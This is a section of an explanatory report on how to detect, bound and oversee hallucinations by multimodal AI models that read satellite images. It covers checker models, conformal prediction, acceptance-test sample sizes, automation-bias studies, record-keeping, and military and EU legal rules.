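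The comparison also limits how many hallucinations it can have caught. The checker flagged 29% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, while the experts' ratings imply that 47% contained hallucinations. Even if every flag was right, it missed more than a third of them. For Qwen2-VL, it flagged 13% when the experts' figure was 32%, so it missed at least 60%. (These are estimates, because the experts scored a random sample and the checker scored every answer.)

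The likely reason is the training data. The checker learned from good and deliberately false answers written by a larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, and the validation set was produced the same way. Those false answers may plainly contradict the image, but real hallucinations often match what a model has learned to predict for such a scene, and a small checker may have learned the same pattern.

The checker is about 13 times faster than Qwen-VL-Max run without reference answers, so it could help an operator choose which answers to examine first, but not which ones to skip.

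### Separate detectors and sensors

A check is more useful if it is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes. One option is to have other software do the measuring instead of the language model. In *Segmentation-driven statistics-aware workflow for detailed scene description of UAV images*, Parulekar and Ramiya used a segmentation model to label every pixel in drone images of the German city of Vaihingen. Software then calculated the share of each land type, the number of buildings and cars, and the main colours. A language model received only these results and turned them into prose.

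Given the images directly for comparison, Florence-2, a multimodal model from Microsoft, reported an autumn scene because the leaves looked red. The images were in false colour, which displays healthy vegetation as red. The segmentation system avoided this error because it didn't have to infer a season from the colours.

An analyst can check a statement such as "buildings cover 42.8% of the image" by tracing it to the labelled pixels. But if the segmentation model labels a car park as a roof, the text will repeat the mistake, as Parulekar and Ramiya acknowledge. Their scores also don't measure accuracy. One counts how often a number is followed by a word, so "forty cars" and "four cars" score the same, whichever is right. The system's instructions also allow the language model to add a sentence on what the figures imply for planners, which may be speculative.

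Another option is to keep the multimodal model and compare its reports with those of a conventional object detector. Take the earlier model that is right 87% of the time about ships, in a search of 10,000 tiles of which 100 contain one. It reports 87 real ships and 1,287 false ones. Suppose a detector confirms 85% of the real ships and 2% of the false ones:

precision = 74 ÷ (74 + 26) = 74%

Precision rises from 6% to 74%, although the two systems together find 74 ships instead of 87. If both systems mistake breaking waves for ships, the detector might confirm 30% of the false reports instead of 2%. That would leave about 386 false reports and reduce precision to 16%. An operator has to measure how often the two systems make the same mistake, because their separate accuracy scores don't show it.

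Whether to require both systems to agree depends on what they are looking for. In a search for ships, requiring agreement removes false alarms. In a search for schools or playgrounds near a planned target, a report from either system should be enough to stop and look. With the same figures and independent errors, at least one of the two systems would report 98% of the real cases.

Radar is another possible check on a ship reported from an optical image. A metal ship usually returns a strong signal, while white water that looks like a hull may not. But the radar image may have been taken hours later, after the ship had left, so a mismatch doesn't prove the first report was false.

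### Declining to answer

When the evidence is weak and no second source is available, the system can abstain. An instruction not to guess wasn't enough on RSHBench, so software outside the model may have to decide when to abstain. That software can use a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer or how often the model repeats the answer when asked several times.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the software withholds the 300 answers with the lowest scores. If 150 of the withheld answers are wrong, 50 errors remain among the other 700, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, about 60 of the withheld answers would be wrong, and the error rate would stay at about 20%. Asking the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

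Tiles on which the system abstains still need attention, and a commander shouldn't treat them as empty. In a farm count, abstentions can bias the total because hard tiles may hold more or fewer animals than easy ones. Suppose a model abstains on 1,000 tiles with crowded herds of 60 cattle each and counts the other 9,000 correctly, at an average of 5. The true total is 105,000, but an agency that applied the average of 5 to all 10,000 tiles would report 50,000.

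### Setting the cut-off with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses cases with known answers to set the cut-off for accepting a label, because a cut-off chosen by intuition has no known error rate. The method returns a set of labels, rather than just one, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability.

Suppose an agency wants to classify buildings and accepts a 10% chance that the set leaves out the correct label. It gathers 999 random images of buildings whose use it has established and which the model has not trained on. For each image, it calculates a score:

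score = 1 − probability that the model gives to the correct label

A high score means that the model found the truth unlikely. The agency sorts the 999 scores and takes the one in this position as its cut-off:

(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900th smallest

For a new image, the software scores every possible label in the same way and keeps those with scores at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, it keeps labels with a probability of at least 20%. A building that the model rates as 50% school, 35% barracks and 15% warehouse gets the set "school or barracks". The system can then abstain and send the image to an analyst, who knows which two uses to distinguish.

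The method works because the new image is one more draw from the same population. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This gives the guarantee:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 90%

The guarantee holds however poor the model is. A weak model produces large sets of labels, which are less useful but still contain the correct label at the guaranteed rate.

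The 90% is an average over all images and all possible calibration samples. With a given sample of 999, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't apply separately to the images that get a single label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new images get a single label and 400 get several. All 100 permitted errors could be among the 600, and then one in six of the single labels would be wrong.

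The guarantee also does not apply to each type of building separately. If schools are rare, the system could leave out the correct label for most of them and still reach 90% overall. An agency can set a separate cut-off for schools, but for a 1% error rate it needs at least 99 schools in the calibration sample. With exactly 99, the cut-off is the highest score among them.

A multimodal model's free-text description of an image isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to such text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits a text into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated cut-off. It guarantees a minimum probability that all the remaining claims are correct. They tested it on text questions and mathematics. To calibrate it for overhead images, someone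 would first have to check many claims against the pictures.

### Why a new region can break the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the new images differ systematically from the calibration images. Suppose 80% of the calibration images come from a region where the sets contain the correct label 92% of the time, and the other 20% come from a region where they do so 82% of the time. The average is the promised 90%. If the agency then uses the system only in the second region, the sets will contain the correct label 82% of the time, and the output will not show the drop.

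Differences between places and years can be much larger than this. For *WILDS* (2021), a set of tests for distribution shift, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier on satellite images from before 2013 to recognise how people used buildings and land. It was about 60% accurate on other images from the same years, 53% on images from 2016 onwards, and only 32% on the later images from Africa, the region where it did worst.

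Koh and colleagues did not test conformal prediction in that experiment. But a model that makes more errors will probably also give the correct label a low probability more often, which pushes more scores above the old cut-off. A system calibrated on the earlier images could therefore fall far short of its 90% target in Africa while still meeting it on images like the earlier ones.

One remedy is to recalibrate with local images. With 99 of them, the cut-off for a 10% error rate is the 90th smallest score, and the guarantee again holds on average. With so few images, though, actual coverage could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%, against a target of 90%. Another remedy, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019), is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This assumes that the same image would have the same label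 in both places, which may not be true if similar long sheds house chickens in one country and soldiers in another.

Reconnaissance has a further difficulty because an opponent can change what appears in the images. Camouflage or a new type of decoy can produce images unlike any in the calibration sample, even if that sample was collected locally last month.

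## Testing, human review and legal responsibility

Safeguards that work in one region can fail in another, so an organisation needs evidence from the conditions in which it will use a model. An acceptance test provides some of that evidence. Before relying on the system, the buyer sets the pass marks and then tests it using its own images.

### Testing on unfamiliar places, seasons and sensors

Developers often train a model on a random share of their images and test it on the rest. With overhead images, this can overstate the model's accuracy because neighbouring tiles look alike. If one tile of a valley is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the valley.

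Pierre Ploton and colleagues measured the effect in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), using an inventory of 11.8 million trees to predict forest biomass in central Africa. Their model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass when they split the data into training and test sets at random, but almost none when they tested it only on places far from the training data.

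Testers can hold out whole regions, so that no tile from a test region appears in training. They can do the same with seasons and sensors. If a model was trained on summer images from one satellite, they can test it on winter images from that satellite, summer images from a second satellite, and winter images from the second satellite. The last test is needed because some problems appear only when the season and the sensor both change.

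Testing a map far from its training data can also be too strict. Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that this makes the map look less accurate than it is in the area it covers, and they recommend testing on a random sample of that area instead. An agency that maps the same country every year should follow their advice, but a military that may have to search anywhere should test on regions left out of the training data.

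Buyers of a general-purpose multimodal model rarely know which images it was trained on, so the safest test images are those taken after the model's release. The test should use the same prompt, tile size and preprocessing as the real work, and include empty scenes and questions about absent objects. Each region, season and sensor needs its own score, because a model that is right 95% of the time overall may still fail on most winter radar images.

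### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a buyer wants a false positive rate below 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false reports in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that makes no false reports on 100 empty tiles could still have a true false-report rate of about 3%. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If a model makes no false reports on n empty tiles, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 empty tiles with no false reports.

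A larger test can allow a few errors. The last column of the table shows how often a model would pass if its true error rate were 0.05%, half the allowed maximum.

| False reports allowed | 95% upper limit | Empty tiles needed | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 10,500 | 57% |

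The smallest test takes little work but rejects most good models. Testers also have to set the number of tiles in advance. If they keep adding tiles after each failure until the model passes, they will accept too many bad models.

Missed objects need a separate test. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of missile launchers, a military would need to test it on about 300 images of launchers without a miss, which may be more images than it has. Testing each set of conditions separately also requires many more images. Four regions, three seasons and two sensors make 24 combinations, so testing 3,000 empty tiles for each would take 72,000 tiles.

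The rule assumes independent trials, but tiles from the same image share its haze, season and sun angle. A standard correction is:

effective number of tiles = number of tiles ÷ [1 + (tiles per image − 1) × correlation]

If 3,000 tiles come from 30 images and the correlation between errors within an image is 0.1, the test provides only as much information as about 275 independent tiles. When the test finds no errors, this raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. The correlation can't be estimated from an error-free test, so the safest approach is to draw a few tiles from each of many images.

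### Monitoring after release

A model that passes testing can still get worse in use, because the supplier updates it or the images change. To detect this, staff can check a random sample of its answers against the original images every week. This sample, like the one for a cattle count, has to include places where the model reported nothing.

Suppose a model normally gives a false answer 5% of the time, and staff check 200 answers a week. They would expect to find about ten false answers and could investigate whenever they found 17 or more. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubled to 10%, staff would find at least 17 false answers in about 80% of weeks. The same check would be nearly useless for detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, since most weekly samples would contain no errors at either rate. A new model version, sensor or prompt should therefore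 go through a new acceptance test rather than be left to the weekly check.

Some military projects may lack such monitoring. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show how common it is for projects to lack monitoring.

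### What a reviewer needs

Human review can catch errors that testing missed, but only if the reviewer has a way to check the model's answer. The reviewer needs the original image, because resizing may have removed an object from the copy the model received, or sharpening may have added one. The reviewer also needs the image's date and evidence that doesn't come from the same image or database entry as the answer.

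Time is often the main limit on human review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which a US Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each. That could be enough to compare two images, but probably not to find out who uses a building.

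The reviewer must also have the authority to reject an answer without first proving it wrong. Review adds little protection if a doubtful case goes ahead unless the reviewer can show that a building is a school.

Even a reviewer with all of this may miss errors because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone checking a model that is nearly always right faces a similar problem.

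Managers can measure how many false answers reviewers catch by adding known false answers to the queue, much as airport scanners add images of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. If reviewers reject 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 60% of real errors of that kind. Each planted answer needs a reliable marker so that it can't leave the queue as a real report.

### Experiments on automation bias

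In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds with partly or fully hidden features. In most rounds, they answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or still in testing. It was right or wrong at random.

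People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

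Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. The participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser. The switching rates measure how much people relied on advice, but not how often it misled them.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

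These percentages probably understate the effect of bad advice, because they appear to include rounds in which the wrong advice agreed with a wrong first answer, so there was nothing to switch. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machine advice. But judging by the number of rounds they analysed, they seem to have counted people as rejecting the AI's advice even when those people were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

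The cadets had more training in both AI and military decisions, but the study can't show that the training caused the difference. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the public made almost no distinction. That is sensible if the testing was good, but a misleading test result could therefore do more harm among trained users.

The cadets were not working image analysts, and the pictures were not satellite images. Radiologists are closer to image analysts in some ways, because they look for small signs in large images and have years of practice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40, the suggestion was wrong for 12. Radiologists at all experience levels were right about 80% of the time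 when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

Wrong advice misled the radiologists far more often than the cadets. The tasks were very different, but one possible reason is that the cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while the radiologists saw it as they read the image. Asking image analysts to record their own reading first would be a simple precaution.

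None of this means that people should distrust machines by default. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the automated systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that crews' habit of following the automated settings made the accidents more likely. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

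### When people and models do better together

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023), is strong evidence that combining AI with human review can work. An AI system scored the mammograms of about 40,000 women for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In a comparison group of similar size, two radiologists read every image without AI. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

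Reconnaissance rarely meets the conditions that helped in that trial. Radiologists read every image, including the low-risk ones, whereas military analysts may never see a tile in which a model found nothing. Biopsies also showed whether a suspected cancer was real, but there is no equivalent test for a suspected camouflaged launcher. Farm counts come closer to these conditions because inspectors can visit a field.

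In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, perhaps because people couldn't tell which of its answers to overrule. An agency should therefore test its analysts, the model and the two together on the same images before assuming that adding a reviewer helps.

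### Records that make an error traceable

When someone discovers a false answer, the organisation needs to find its cause and any other answers with the same fault. The table lists the records this requires.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Image source and identifier, capture date, sensor and ground sample distance | Whether the image was out of date or too coarse |
| Processing steps, and the exact picture sent to the model | Whether resizing removed an object or sharpening added one |
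| Model version, settings and full prompt | Whether an update or a misleading question contributed |
| Full answer and any confidence score | Whether a later summary dropped a warning |
| Reviewer, time spent, evidence seen and decision | Whether the review was independent of the model |
| Every place the answer went, and any later correction | Which copies are still wrong |

If a farm agency finds that a model counted ploughed fields as barns in a panchromatic image, it can use these records to find every other count the same version made from the same kind of image. The last row is easy to neglect. For example, the analyst's note about Minab never reached the target database.

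Saving the picture matters because it may be impossible to rerun the test later. Suppliers retire old models, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Storage space is a weak reason not to save pictures, since a million one-megabyte tiles take up one terabyte.

The Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. Since 8 September, its teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance also treats AI-generated code as unverified input. It doesn't cover AI-generated descriptions of satellite images, but the same principle would suit them.

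### The law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, protects civilians in international armed conflicts. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. Article 52 requires them to presume that a school or house is not in military use if there is doubt.

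The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. Under a 2023 revision of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, commanders must treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Article 57 applies to the people who plan or decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. It does not require AI to be tested, but test results affect what counts as adequate verification. A commander who knows that a model mislabels one school in ten has a strong reason to seek other evidence before striking a building the model has labeled a barracks. Without test results, the commander has little basis for relying on the label.

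The meaning of "feasible" is open to dispute. Many states take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Troops under fire may have seconds to decide, while planners who choose fixed sites before a war have much longer. The UN mission's finding on the Minab strike concerned this duty.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets. If it doesn't, a state could introduce such software without any legal review of its error rate.

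### US military and intelligence rules

The main Pentagon policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon meets specific exemptions.

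A model that reads satellite images for an analyst may not fall under these rules. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the ICRC notes that a system that uses AI only for intelligence analysis isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon. Under this directive, the same model could need senior review if it selected targets aboard an armed drone, but might not if it only suggested targets to a person.

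In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or restricted human judgement. He argued that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow operators to stop them, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

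The deadline was 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, so it is worth checking whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text before relying on it.

Trump's memorandum also calls for reliable and robust AI and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. It sets no error rate and doesn't mention hallucination. It revoked a 2024 memorandum and the associated guidance, which had required tests in realistic conditions for high-impact uses.

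The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, encourage verification and real-time monitoring but aren't binding. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a programme that deals more directly with overhead images. In September 2024, it announced a pilot to accredit AI models by evaluating how their developers build and test them (NGA, 2024). A good process makes errors less likely, but this kind of accreditation doesn't measure a model's error rate in a particular region. DefenseScoop (2024) described the pilot as aimed at computer vision models, so it may not have covered false statements in free text.

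The agency also labels some AI output. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that certain AI-generated products went out in a template stating that no human had worked on them. This label helps the first reader, but it protects later readers only if whoever copies the coordinates into a database copies the label too.

### Principles for official statistics

Statistical offices follow principles that are stricter about error than most AI rules. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, allow agencies to use any type of data source but require them to consider its quality and explain their sources and methods. The 2017 European Statistics Code of Practice calls on offices to regularly validate their source data and results, and to measure and document sampling and other errors.

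In the United States, the Evidence Act of 2018 requires statistical agencies, including the National Agricultural Statistics Service, to carry out credible and accurate statistical work.

None of these texts explicitly requires a hallucination test. But an office that published a model's cattle count without measuring the model's error could hardly claim to follow the European code. A reference sample like the one in the maize example would satisfy the principle better than a benchmark score, because it measures the error in the published total.

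Separate federal rules cover AI in US civilian agencies. Under the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights or safety. AI used to refuse farm payments might qualify, while AI used to estimate a national crop total probably wouldn't.

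### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The exclusion depends on a system's use, so a military image-reading model comes under the Act if a farm ministry adopts it.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers must test these systems, declare their accuracy, build in automatic logs and design them for human oversight, including measures to keep overseers aware of automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III, because the EU postponed their start date from August 2026.

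Annex III doesn't list crop mapping, livestock counts or environmental monitoring, but some related uses, such as checking EU farm payments, could still qualify. It covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits". Area payments probably fall outside this category, because the Act's recitals give healthcare, social security and housing assistance as examples, and many recipients of farm payments are companies. A small farmer who depends on the payments would have the best argument for including them.

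The list also covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A tool that helped police judge satellite evidence of illegal logging could therefore be high-risk. The category wouldn't apply to an importer that uses a similar tool to prepare a statement under the EU Deforestation Regulation, because the importer is not a law enforcement authority.

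The Act separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document their models. Suppliers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These rules don't require suppliers to publish an error rate for satellite images or to test every use a customer might find.

People harmed by a false description may struggle to get compensation. The new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A farmer who loses a payment or a buyer because of a misread image will therefore usually have to rely on an appeal or on other national law.
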